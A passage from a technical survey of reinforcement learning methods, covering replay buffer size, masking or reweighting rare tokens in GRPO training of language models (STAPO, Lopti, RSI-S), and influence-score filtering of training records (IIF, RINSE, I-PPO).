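The contents of small buffers are fresh but highly correlated, which can hinder learning. In a grid maze, a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100, learned quickly with 10,000, and failed to find the best route with 100,000 or a million. In LunarLander, a buffer of 1,000 was best and the two largest failed. When the agent stored its values in a table, which doesn't suffer from correlated data in the same way, the smallest buffer was best.

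Zhang and Sutton proposed a simple fix, combined experience replay. Each batch of ten contains the newest transition and nine random ones, so every transition has an immediate effect. This greatly sped up learning with large buffers in the maze and helped in LunarLander, but it made little difference in the game Pong.

A larger replay buffer can help when each batch includes fresh data. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019), Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan trained agents on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. When an eighth of each batch was new, learning improved as the buffer grew, and the best results came with ten million transitions. When the whole batch came from the buffer, performance fell sharply. They found little benefit from prioritisation and sampled uniformly from the buffer.

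Their theory explains why fresh data is necessary. The agents used V-trace, a method that caps importance ratios, usually at 1, to limit noise. Suppose the old policy turned left 1 per cent of the time and the current one turns left 99 per cent of the time. The ratio for turning left is 99, which V-trace cuts to 1. In effect, V-trace estimates the value of a policy that turns left half the time. If turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.99, and more data from the old policy won't correct it.

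Such large differences are common when several agents share a buffer. Schmitt and colleagues ran groups of nine or ten agents with different settings, such as learning rates, and let each learn from the others' experience. Without a filter, the agents did worse than with no replay at all. Schmitt and colleagues then set a limit on the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that V-trace would in effect evaluate, and rejected data from any situation that exceeded it. With this trust region, sharing sped up learning.

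The rejection rule compares the policies' probabilities for all actions in a situation. ReF-ER compares only their probabilities for the action the old policy took. This is simpler, but it can bias the estimate because the filter may keep some actions from a situation and reject others.

On 57 Atari games, the best agents from groups with shared replay reached a median of 370 per cent of human performance after 50 million steps each, compared with 233 per cent for groups with separate buffers. Both kinds of group collected the same total experience, so the comparison is fair. Comparing a sharing agent with one trained alone would be misleading, because the sharing agent also learns from the experience of eight others. A single agent with its own buffer still reached 431 per cent after 200 million steps, close to the best sharing agent's 448 per cent.

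### Learning values and changing behaviour

Replaying surprising transitions more often has worked best in DQN, which has no separate policy network. A surprising transition changes a DQN agent's preferred action only if it changes which action has the highest value. In robot control, training shifts the policy continuously along the slope of the value estimate, and a large TD error may mean that the slope is unreliable there. The transition can still be used to correct the value network, but it may be better to delay using it to update the policy until the value estimate has improved.

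Training on experience close to the current policy helps both the value network and the policy. When Korniak and colleagues applied their recency rule to each network separately, they attributed 6.6 percentage points of the 12.9 per cent gain to the value network and 6.3 to the policy. Age is a rough substitute for distance from the current policy, as Yao and colleagues found with language models, but ReF-ER measures that distance directly and also filters the data for both networks. An agent could therefore combine the two rules by first excluding distant experience, then training its value network on the surprises that remain and its policy on transitions whose values it already predicts well.

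## Rare tokens with outsized gradients

GRPO trains language models without a value network, so there is no TD error to show which parts of an answer were surprising. The model's own token probabilities can serve a similar purpose. A model occasionally samples a token it gave a very low probability, and that token produces a much larger gradient than an ordinary one. Several methods try to make training faster or more stable by masking such tokens or reducing their influence. Others focus on the positions where the model is uncertain, which often produce these tokens.

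### Gradient size and token probability

A language model computes a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of this is $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_k}{\partial z_k} = 1 - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

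When the model picks token $k$, the update changes that token's score by an amount proportional to $1 - p_k$. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99 per cent, so the rare token's score changes 99 times as much.

The model also picks the rare token less often. Suppose these two tokens are the only options. In 100 attempts, the rare token's score gets one upward push of 0.99 and 99 downward pushes of 0.01. If every attempt had the same advantage, these pushes would cancel. But the single large push accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of their squares, and therefore nearly all the noise. Rare tokens are thus another source of the heavy-tailed gradients that clipping helps to control.

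Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the gradient at every layer of the network lies between two multiples of $1 - p_k$, provided that no layer stretches or shrinks its input without limit. They then tested the effect on a seven-billion-parameter model learning knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the model in almost the same way as updating all tokens. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those tokens directly did.

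A full update should make every token in a well-rewarded answer more likely. Among tokens above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely, which is no better than chance.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured the imbalance in the gradient. The gradient from tokens with probabilities below 20 per cent had 409 per cent of the full gradient's norm, while the gradient from tokens above 80 per cent had 50 per cent. One group's gradient can have a larger norm than the full gradient because contributions in different directions can partly cancel. If the rare tokens contribute $(4, 1)$ and the others contribute $(-3, -1)$, the total is $(1, 0)$, and the rare tokens' contribution is about four times as long as the total.

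Some of the cancellation likely occurs between right and wrong answers, since the same word may appear in both. In the same measurements, the gradient from tokens with positive advantages had 122 per cent of the full gradient's norm, and the gradient from tokens with negative advantages had 92 per cent. If these two parts add up to the full gradient, they must point about 126 degrees apart. Averaging may also inflate the figure for rare tokens, because an average over them alone leaves out the many tokens whose gradients are close to zero.

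### One reward for every token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, because the checker grades only the final result. Training therefore also rewards any mistakes in an answer that the checker accepts. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from training. In one accepted answer, the model wrote that 6901 = 67 × 103 − 1, although 67 × 103 is exactly 6901. It gave the minus sign a probability of 0.02 per cent and the symbol that would have ended the formula 99.48 per cent. As a result, training pushed the minus sign up about 190 times as strongly as it would have pushed the correct symbol. In another accepted answer, the model wrote "Let n yea the number of sides", where it had given "be" a probability of 88 per cent.

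With enough samples, the penalties for a harmful mistake would outweigh the rewards, because the mistake appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. But the model picks a token with a probability of 0.02 per cent only about once in 5,000 tries at the same position, and training typically generates eight or sixteen answers to a question. When a right answer contains such a mistake, the samples that would balance the reward are therefore almost never in the same batch.

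### Weakening rare tokens or updating them separately

Yang and colleagues proposed two remedies that keep every token. Advantage reweighting multiplies a token's advantage by

$$\alpha \, p_k + (1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting for the puzzles, a token with a probability of 1 per cent keeps about 70 per cent of its advantage, while a token at 99 per cent keeps almost all of it. The correction is mild, since the rare token still pulls about 70 times as hard as the common one.

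The other remedy, Lopti, updates the two groups separately:

1. It records each token's probability when the model writes the answers.
2. It masks every token with a probability above 0.5 and updates the policy on the rest.
3. It masks the rare tokens instead and updates the policy on the common ones.

The order matters because the first update changes the probabilities of the common tokens. If it wrongly lowers a good token's probability from 0.95 to 0.90, that token's gradient doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so the second update corrects it more strongly. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, the model did worse than with plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data.

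On the puzzles, after five passes through the data, a three-billion-parameter model scored 35.9 per cent higher with reweighting than with plain GRPO, 38.5 per cent higher with Lopti and 46.2 per cent higher with both, in relative terms. The advantage became clearer late in training and was largest on puzzles with many characters. The plain model was still improving slowly, so the gains may partly reflect faster learning. But the gap was widening late in training, which also suggests a higher final score. Lopti needs more computation per batch because it updates the policy twice.

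The effect was much smaller in mathematics. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 problems averaged 38.98 per cent with GRPO, 40.01 with reweighting and 39.59 with Lopti. On a different set of 57,000 problems, the averages were 39.83, 41.09 and 40.66. Accuracy levelled off within about 100 steps, so the two methods raised the final score more than they sped up training. Combining them gave no further improvement.

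Common tokens still matter despite their small gradients. Masking them greatly reduced plain GRPO's performance on the puzzles. Reweighting needed tuning for each task. On the puzzles, values of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO, but 0.1 worked best in mathematics. Lopti used the same threshold for both.

### Masking one token in 10,000

STAPO, the method that Liu and colleagues built, removes some rare tokens from the update completely. To choose them, it also considers how sure the model was about the next token, which it measures by entropy:

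$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69.

Suppose the model picks a token with a probability of 2 per cent. If there are 50 equally likely tokens, the entropy is 3.9 and the choice is unremarkable. If a single other token has the remaining 98 per cent, the entropy is only 0.1 and the choice looks like a slip. The push on the chosen token's score is 0.98 in both cases. For an advantage of 1, the length of the gradient over all the scores is

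$$\sqrt{1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2}$$

This comes to 0.99 in the uncertain case and 1.39 in the confident one, where the update also sharply lowers the score of the single most likely token. Confidence therefore adds at most about 40 per cent to a rare token's gradient over the scores. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller difference in training, where the mean gradient norm of rare tokens was 11 per cent higher at confident positions than at uncertain ones. The stronger reason to treat the two cases differently is that a rare token at a confident position is more likely to be a mistake.

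STAPO masks a token if it meets three conditions:

- The answer has a positive advantage.
- The model gave the token a probability below 0.2 per cent.
- The entropy at that position is among the lowest three quarters in the batch.

After the first part of training, fewer than one token in 10,000 met all three conditions. Liu and colleagues call these tokens spurious, but the rule only detects that a token was unexpected, so it also flags harmless word choices, such as dividing sweets "between" rather than "among" 21 people.

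The STAPO paper reports results for three Qwen3 base models, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. STAPO builds on a simple recipe called JustRL, so comparing the two shows roughly what the mask adds. In the table, the first number comes from sampling with the model's full probabilities. The number in brackets comes from trimmed sampling, which sharpens the probabilities and excludes the least likely tokens.

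| Method | 1.7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.92 (31.04) | 56.24 (55.26) | 61.49 (60.53) |
| Highest-entropy 20 per cent | 29.60 (33.05) | 57.63 (58.00) | 60.77 (64.53) |
| JustRL | 31.10 (34.73) | 50.70 (56.42) | 55.74 (66.71) |
| STAPO | 36.85 (36.74) | 60.96 (60.18) | 67.76 (67.80) |

STAPO led the next-best method by 3.3 to 6.3 points with full sampling, but by only 1.1 to 2.2 points with trimmed sampling. On the largest model, its lead over JustRL shrank from 12 points to about 1. Trimmed sampling is an ordinary test-time setting that blocks improbable tokens, so on that model, much of the mask's benefit seems to come from preventing errors that this setting also prevents.

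The mask mainly prevented training from deteriorating. Entropy rose out of control with JustRL and collapsed with GRPO. With STAPO, entropy stayed steady and accuracy on AIME 2024 held up past 3,000 steps. STAPO also reached the highest training reward, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many steps it saved.

In their most informative test, they used the smallest model and masked different groups of rare tokens in correct answers. Masking those at confident positions worked best, while masking those at uncertain positions clearly hurt performance. Random masking fell in between and came closer to the best result as it covered more tokens. Since all the candidates were rare tokens with positive advantages, this test isolates the effect of the model's confidence better than the comparison with other methods does.

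### When rewarding rare tokens helps

Rewarding a rare token spreads out the model's probabilities, while rewarding a common one concentrates them. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, worked out how each kind of update changes entropy at that position:

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

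Most tokens in a correct answer are common, so rewarding the answer usually makes the model more certain. It then samples fewer rare tokens, which removes the updates that would have kept entropy up. Eventually its answers to a question become nearly identical, and the model learns little from comparing them.

STARE therefore does the reverse of STAPO. When average entropy falls below a target, it gives more weight to the rarest tokens in correct answers, and it returns to ordinary GRPO once entropy recovers. It outscored DAPO and other methods by 4 to 8 per cent in average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 and kept training stable for thousands of steps.

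The two results are compatible because STAPO corrects uncontrolled entropy growth in the recipe it builds on, while STARE corrects entropy collapse in its base recipe. Luo and colleagues also show that, for long answers and large batches, a slight change in the weight of rare tokens can reverse the overall trend in entropy. This may help explain how masking so few tokens could stabilise a whole run.

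### Training only where the model is unsure

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by entropy alone. They first examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between two tokens. The high-entropy tokens were often words that determined the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". The lowest-entropy tokens usually completed a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

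Making the model's choices more random at uncertain positions gave much better results than doing so elsewhere, where the added randomness could produce nonsense. Making choices less random at uncertain positions hurt performance most.

Wang and colleagues then trained with DAPO but masked the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025, compared with training on every token. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 5.21 and 4.79 points, while an eight-billion-parameter one scored about the same. Training on only the low-entropy tokens was much worse. Keeping 10 or 50 per cent of tokens also did worse than keeping 20 per cent. The reported gains are in final score, without a corresponding saving in rollouts.

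Masking so many tokens removes less of the gradient than one might expect, because most tokens chosen at confident positions are near-certain and have tiny gradients. The rule of Wang and colleagues also masks every token that STAPO would mask in the same batch, since STAPO masks only tokens in the lowest 75 per cent by entropy. Yet entropy rose uncontrollably when Liu and colleagues trained with this rule, possibly because it also removes the many small updates that reinforce common tokens and hold entropy down.

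Training mainly on uncertain positions seems to conflict with weakening improbable tokens, because uncertain positions often produce such tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the conflict to differences in how often each batch is reused. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch, while Wang and colleagues made 16. With more updates, the importance ratios of rare tokens spread out much faster than those of common ones. In theory, the variance of these ratios grows with $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A fit to 54,173 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90 instead of 2.

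Rare tokens leave PPO's clipping band more often and lose their gradients. They dominate the update while the data is nearly on-policy, but after many updates common tokens dominate. Most of the clipped tokens were improbable choices at positions where the model was confident, so ordinary clipping already removes some of the tokens that STAPO targets.

The same work compared the methods at both settings, using a seven-billion-parameter model and six mathematics benchmarks. It also introduced and tested ACPO, which groups tokens by probability and widens the clipping band for groups whose ratios vary more.

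| Method | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 38.70 | 35.97 |
| Weaker updates from rare tokens | 33.42 | 26.47 |
| Highest-entropy 20 per cent | 35.41 | 35.02 |
| Lowest-entropy 80 per cent | 35.62 | 30.11 |
| ACPO | 39.86 | 38.66 |

The declines between the columns fit the explanation. When clipping was already removing many rare tokens, the score for weakening them fell much further than the score for the high-entropy rule, which hardly fell. The scores themselves support the explanation less, because neither rule beat DAPO at either setting, and weakening rare tokens scored lower than the high-entropy rule with two updates per batch, where it should have had the advantage. It did slightly better than DAPO when the seven-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions about tables, so its value may depend on the task.

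ACPO ranked first in 15 of 18 comparisons across three kinds of task. It usually gives rare tokens the widest clipping band, so it keeps more of their updates than a fixed band would. Filtering rare tokens more strictly is therefore not always faster or more accurate, even when their large gradients create noise.

### Surprise relative to uncertainty

Neither probability nor entropy alone separates the two cases in the 2 per cent example. Probability is the same in both, while entropy describes the position and says nothing about which token the model picked there. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, combine them in the Relative Surprisal Index:

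$$\mathrm{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\ln p_k}{H}$$

The quantity $-\ln p_k$ is called surprisal, and entropy is its average over all the tokens the model might pick. A token whose surprisal equals the entropy at its position has an index of 0. A highly predictable token has an index near 1, and one with above-average surprisal has a negative index. In the example, the 2 per cent token has an index of 0 when it is one of 50 equally likely options, and about −39 when one other token has the remaining 98 per cent.

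The method, RSI-S, trains only on tokens whose index is between two limits. The lower limit is −6, so a token is masked if its surprisal is more than seven times the average for its position. The upper limit masks predictable tokens and varies with model size, from 0.95 for the smallest model to 0.8 for the largest. A theorem relates the index to how the gradient and entropy change together, but it does not determine these limits.

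The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024 to 2026 and three years of AMC, an easier competition. Every method ran for 160 rounds of eight updates.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.15 | 18.53 | 29.05 |
| Highest-entropy 20 per cent | 11.64 | 17.86 | 29.88 |
| Weaker updates from rare tokens | 11.83 | 18.32 | 28.87 |
| RSI-S | 14.25 | 21.83 | 31.24 |

After the same number of updates, RSI-S was 2.1 to 3.3 points more accurate than GRPO, and its answers were shorter. Most of the improvement came from AMC, while the gains on AIME were all below 0.7 points. These results don't include an estimate of how much sooner RSI-S reached GRPO's accuracy.

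The gains also depended heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 0.9 for every model, the improvements were 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 points. Lv and colleagues argue that larger models need a lower limit because they learn less from predictable tokens. But the main results used the best limit found for each model, and each run used a single random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

On the three-billion-parameter model, the two limits worked better together than alone. Masking only the very surprising tokens raised accuracy by 0.61 points over GRPO, and masking only the predictable ones lowered it by 0.08. Masking both raised it by 3.30. Fixed probability limits did worse than GRPO, even the loosest, which kept tokens with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent. A fixed limit treats a token with a probability of 2 per cent the same way whether the model strongly favoured another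 token or gave 50 tokens equal probability.

*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) appears to take the opposite approach by keeping the 20 per cent of tokens with the largest estimated gradients. This method beat selection by entropy on mathematics, code and common-sense questions, with gains of about one to three points in mathematics. Computing every token's gradient would take too long, so the method estimates it by multiplying the token's entropy by the size of its weight in the update. The estimate works well when the chosen token had a high probability, which is the usual case.

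It fails when the model is confident in one token but samples an unlikely one. In the 2 per cent example, with equal weights, the confident case has the larger gradient (1.39 against 0.99), but the method gives it a score about 40 times lower. So a rule meant to keep large gradients tends to mask the same tokens as STAPO.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) describes a related method that adjusts the size of the reward or penalty instead of masking tokens. It reinforces uncertain decisions more in successful answers and penalizes confident ones more in failed answers. It uses entropy to divide the credit within an answer, so a mistake at a confident position in a correct answer receives less of the reward.

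These methods are broadly based on the idea that an improbable token is most likely to be harmful where the model was confident and most likely to be useful where it was unsure. STAPO's masking test gives the most direct evidence for this. Yang and colleagues' remedies don't make this distinction, which may be one reason they did worse than plain GRPO on all three models in the RSI-S tests. But a model can be confident in a wrong step, and if it happens to sample the right one instead, the correct token looks just like a slip. Methods such as Lp-Reg and CISPO are designed to avoid this problem by preserving more of the signal from rare tokens.

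## Filtering by direction: influence scores

A token's probability and the entropy at its position are indirect signs of whether reinforcing the token will help. A more direct test compares the weight change a sample would cause with the change that would raise expected reward. If the two point in opposing directions, a filter can drop the sample before the update, regardless of how much it would change the policy.

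### The dot product of two gradients

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a score of this kind, called TracIn. Let $f(\theta)$ be a quantity that training should raise, and let $g_i$ be the gradient from sample $i$. A training step on that sample alone moves the weights by $\eta g_i$, so for a small step

$$f(\theta + \eta g_i) - f(\theta) \approx \eta \, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i$$

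If $\nabla f = (1, 2)$ and the sample's gradient is $(3, -1)$, the dot product is 1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises $f$ by about 0.01. A sample with gradient $(1, -1)$ has a dot product of −1 and lowers $f$ by the same amount. TracIn adds up these effects over all the training steps that used the sample:

$$I_i = \sum_j \eta_j \, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_i(\theta_j)$$

The formula fits real training only roughly, because it assumes one sample per batch and plain gradient descent without momentum, which would be far too slow in practice (*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). Most large models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW instead. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) developed a version of the score for AdamW, but tested it only in supervised learning.

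### Iterative influence-based filtering

In supervised learning, $f$ can be the model's performance on a fixed test set. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because a changed policy visits different situations. Each record also affects which data the agent collects later, and a dot product of gradients leaves that out. Hu and colleagues limit both problems by scoring records only within the round that collected them. Their target is

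$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \, \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where the $N$ records and their advantages stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. Raising $f$ makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Their method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), repeats this cycle:

1. The current policy collects a buffer of records, as in ordinary PPO.
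2. The algorithm computes the gradient of $f$ over the whole buffer.
3. It takes the dot product of that gradient with each record's own PPO gradient.
4. Among the records with negative scores, it drops a share $p$, starting with the most negative.
5. PPO trains on the remaining records, and the improved policy collects the next buffer.

TracIn would require a full training pass to obtain the weights at every step. IIF uses only the weights at the start of the round, so scoring is fast. In FrozenLake, scoring took 0.11 seconds per round, while PPO's optimisation took about 2 seconds.

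### Why the same buffer can serve as the yardstick

IIF seems circular because the buffer that contains the misleading records also supplies the target. At the start of a round, every importance ratio is 1, so the gradient of $f$ equals the average policy gradient over the buffer. Ignoring the terms that train the value network, a record's score therefore measures whether its gradient aligns with that average.

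Suppose the right change along some direction is positive. Of 100 records, 80 have a gradient of +1 and 20 have a gradient of −1 because their advantages are wrong. The average is 0.6, so the 20 misleading records get negative scores, and dropping them raises the average to 1. If 60 records were misleading, the average would be −0.2. The filter would then drop the 40 good records, and the policy would move five times as far in the wrong direction as it would without filtering.

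The method works as long as the average points in the right direction, which PPO also needs in order to improve. Hu and colleagues saw the method fail in round 9 of Highway, a driving task, where ordinary PPO got worse and filtering made the result worse still. They argue that such failures matter little if PPO improves overall.

They also tested single rounds by retraining the policy from the same starting point with all the negative records removed. This mostly led to higher returns than training on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of records at random mostly led to lower returns.

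Even when PPO is improving, the average gradient used to score records is noisy. Suppose the true gradient along some direction is zero, and 100 records each push by +1 or −1 at random. Their average will typically be about +0.1 or −0.1. Dropping every record that pushes against the average moves it to +1 or −1, which makes the random error about ten times larger. A real score adds up thousands of directions, which weakens this effect, but a record that agrees with the average can still point away from the true gradient.

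Some of the speed-up may also come from longer steps, since filtering raises the average gradient from 0.6 to 1 in the first example. Hu and colleagues capped the length of every update's gradient at 0.5, which prevents longer steps whenever the cap is active, but they do not report how often the cap was active.

### Results in games, control and detoxification

IIF matched ordinary PPO's best performance in 20 to 67 per cent fewer training rounds across six environments, with three random seeds each. It reached that level in 29 per cent less time in BipedalWalker, a walking task, and in up to 72 per cent less time in MiniGrid, a navigation task. Its final performance was also higher in almost every environment. Dropping data at random did worse than dropping none.

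The best share of harmful records to drop varied by task. The table gives the average reduction in training rounds across a range of performance levels that ordinary PPO reached.

| Share of negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
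| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Dropping every negative record was usually worse than dropping some. The difference was tiny in FrozenLake and Acrobot but large in LunarLander, where the saving fell from 28 to 9 per cent. MiniGrid was an exception on this measure, although Hu and colleagues describe dropping all negative records as less stable and worse in final performance.

Their explanation is that influence scores aren't additive. Each score estimates the effect of removing one record while keeping all the others. If 60 of 100 records each contribute +1 to the gradient and 40 contribute −1, the average is 0.2. Dropping half of the negative records raises it to 0.5, and dropping all of them raises it to 1. The step is then five times as long as it would be without filtering, which may be too far for a gradient computed at the starting point.

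In the detoxification task, IIF dropped about half the data and took about a quarter as long as ordinary PPO. In each round, GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, continued 256 short prompts by 30 tokens, and a classifier rewarded text that was not hateful. Hu and colleagues then tested the model on different prompts with a different classifier. IIF converged at a higher reward than PPO and matched PPO's performance in 17 per cent of the time.

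This result required changing the target $f$. With the original $f$, the filtered model improved faster than PPO at first but soon levelled off and ended no better. The successful version scored each continuation as a whole, using the advantage at its last token, where the classifier's output arrives.

The fourfold cut in time also depends on short answers. Generating and scoring them took less than 2 seconds per round, while the unfiltered update took 86. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with reasoning answers of up to 8,192 tokens, generation took 320 seconds per step and the update took 36. Halving that update time would save only 5 per cent of the total, so a filter applied after the rollout would have to reduce the number of rounds to save much more.

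### What the harmful records had in common

Records with the most negative scores tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues compared each advantage in the buffer with a more reliable estimate, obtained by averaging the rewards that followed the same action in the same situation. Many of the harmful records had an advantage of the wrong sign, and the error was often large. This was true in rounds 2, 5 and 10. In MiniGrid, harmful records included moves away from the goal that the algorithm had marked as better than average.

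If wrong advantages are the problem, an engineer could detect them directly, without computing gradients. Two such rules dropped records whose two advantage estimates had opposite signs, starting with the worst. In FrozenLake, agents trained with either rule learned about as fast as with IIF. In MiniGrid, which has many more situations, they did worse than with ordinary PPO. The MiniGrid buffer rarely contains the same situation twice, so the second estimate is noisy too. IIF doesn't need repeated visits, because records from different situations affect the same network weights.

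TD error was an even less reliable guide. Favouring records with large TD errors sped up learning in FrozenLake, but in LunarLander it slowed learning and made results more variable between runs. Hu and colleagues ranked the records in PPO's buffer by TD error, as in prioritized experience replay, and drew them with probability proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{0.6}$. In a buffer of 2,048 records, the one with the largest TD error is then drawn about 97 times as often as the one with the smallest.

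They suggest that TD error suits prioritized replay better than PPO because prioritized replay draws from a large and varied store, while PPO uses a small, fresh batch in which the value network's errors make up much of the TD error. PPO also uses the same record to update the policy, which a wrong advantage directly harms.

### Records whose benefit comes later

IIF scores a record by its effect on a single round of training. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that this effect can reverse over later rounds. They removed individual records in LunarLander and measured the effect after one or more further rounds of training. Some records that helped steady the lander looked harmful at first but improved the policy in the long run, and some records that looked helpful at first proved harmful. Short-term scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

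To estimate long-term effects without retraining for every record, their method follows a small difference in the weights through later updates. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference after $j$ later steps between a run that used the record and one that didn't. Ignoring the record's effect on future data,

$$\Delta_j \approx (I - \eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1}, \qquad \text{long-term influence} \approx \nabla f(\theta_{\text{end}}) \cdot \Delta_{\text{end}}$$

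where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ holds the second derivatives of the loss at step $j$. In directions where the loss curves strongly upwards, later training soon removes the difference. In flat directions the difference persists.

Suppose the target's gradient is $(1, 1)$ and a record changes the weights by $(-2, 1)$. The dot product is −1, so the record looks harmful. If each later step halves the first component and leaves the second alone, the remaining change after two steps is $(-0.5, 1)$ and the dot product is +0.5. A filter like IIF would have removed this record, even though later training undoes most of the damage and keeps the benefit.

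A record can also influence which data the policy collects afterwards. The full RL-IF score includes this effect, and a version that needs less compute leaves it out. Liu and colleagues compared both with TracIn by removing random sets of 4,096 records, retraining, and checking how well each score predicted the change. Both versions of RL-IF predicted it better than TracIn but left most of the variation unexplained. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, the correlation was 0.06 for TracIn and 0.19 for both versions of RL-IF. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.14 and 0.22.

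The effect on later data mattered more in the FrozenLake experiment, which removed single records. The full score had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effect, compared with 0.54 for TracIn and 0.46 for the lower-compute version. The filter still uses that version because the full score takes more compute and predicted no better on the two walking tasks.

### RINSE

Liu and colleagues built these scores into a training method, RINSE, which scores several rounds together:

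1. Train with ordinary PPO for up to five rounds and save all the data. Stop early if the average return falls.
2. Use the policy at the end of this window, with data it has generated itself, as the target.
3. Score every record in the window by its long-term influence.
4. Drop a share of the records with negative scores.
5. Return to the policy from the start of the window and train it again on the remaining data.

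Repeating the training takes extra computation but no extra experience. Hu's group used a version of PPO with clipping, but this version penalises KL divergence instead because the derivation requires a smooth objective.

The table compares how much experience and time each filter needed to reach 90, 95 and 100 per cent of ordinary PPO's best performance, averaged over the three levels. Ordinary PPO is set to 100, so lower is better.

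| Task | IIF, experience | RINSE, experience | IIF, time | RINSE, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE saved an average of 42.8 per cent of rollouts. The figures in the table average about 44 per cent for RINSE and about 32 per cent for IIF. RINSE also had the highest peak reward on all six tasks. Its gain was especially large on Ant, where it reached 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for ordinary PPO. Tuning is unlikely to explain RINSE's lead over IIF, because both methods dropped the share of records that worked best for IIF.

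The time savings were much less consistent. Both filters took longer than ordinary PPO on Ant and FrozenLake. When Liu and colleagues counted only the time to reach PPO's full peak, both were slower on Hopper as well. Scoring and retraining added between 62 and 128 per cent to the time each round took, and needing less experience couldn't make up for this where experience was quick to collect. On Ant, collecting data took 1.5 seconds per round, while ordinary training took 17.7. On a physical robot, collecting data would take longer than training, so RINSE's saving in experience would matter far more.

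IIF added 33 per cent to the time on FrozenLake, whereas in the earlier result it saved 31 per cent. The two groups used different versions of PPO and averaged over different performance levels. FrozenLake rounds also take only seconds, so which method is faster could depend on how efficient the scoring code is.

On HalfCheetah, dropping half or all of the negative records led to lower final returns than using no filter, while on Ant every proportion tested helped. Dropping 10 to 20 per cent of the negative records worked best overall. Scoring over more rounds improved results up to about five rounds. Beyond that, the data came from policies too different from the one being retrained, which is the usual problem with off-policy data.

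In a detoxification task with the same language model as before, RINSE was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF. IIF's advantage over ordinary training was smaller than in the original test, probably in part because both filters dropped only a tenth of the negative examples instead of all of them. At equal toxicity, the RINSE model's text was also slightly more fluent and varied than the unfiltered model's, so the RINSE model had not simply learned to write bland or repetitive text.

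### A yardstick made of human solutions

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied the idea to reasoning problems with a method called I-PPO. It replaces the buffer-based target with a validation set of solutions written or preferred by humans. In each round, the algorithm:

1. generates eight answers to each of 64 questions, for a buffer of 512;
2. computes the gradient that would make the human solutions more likely;
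3. scores each answer by the dot product of that gradient with the answer's PPO gradient;
4. drops every answer with a negative score;
5. multiplies each remaining answer's weight by its score divided by the average score.

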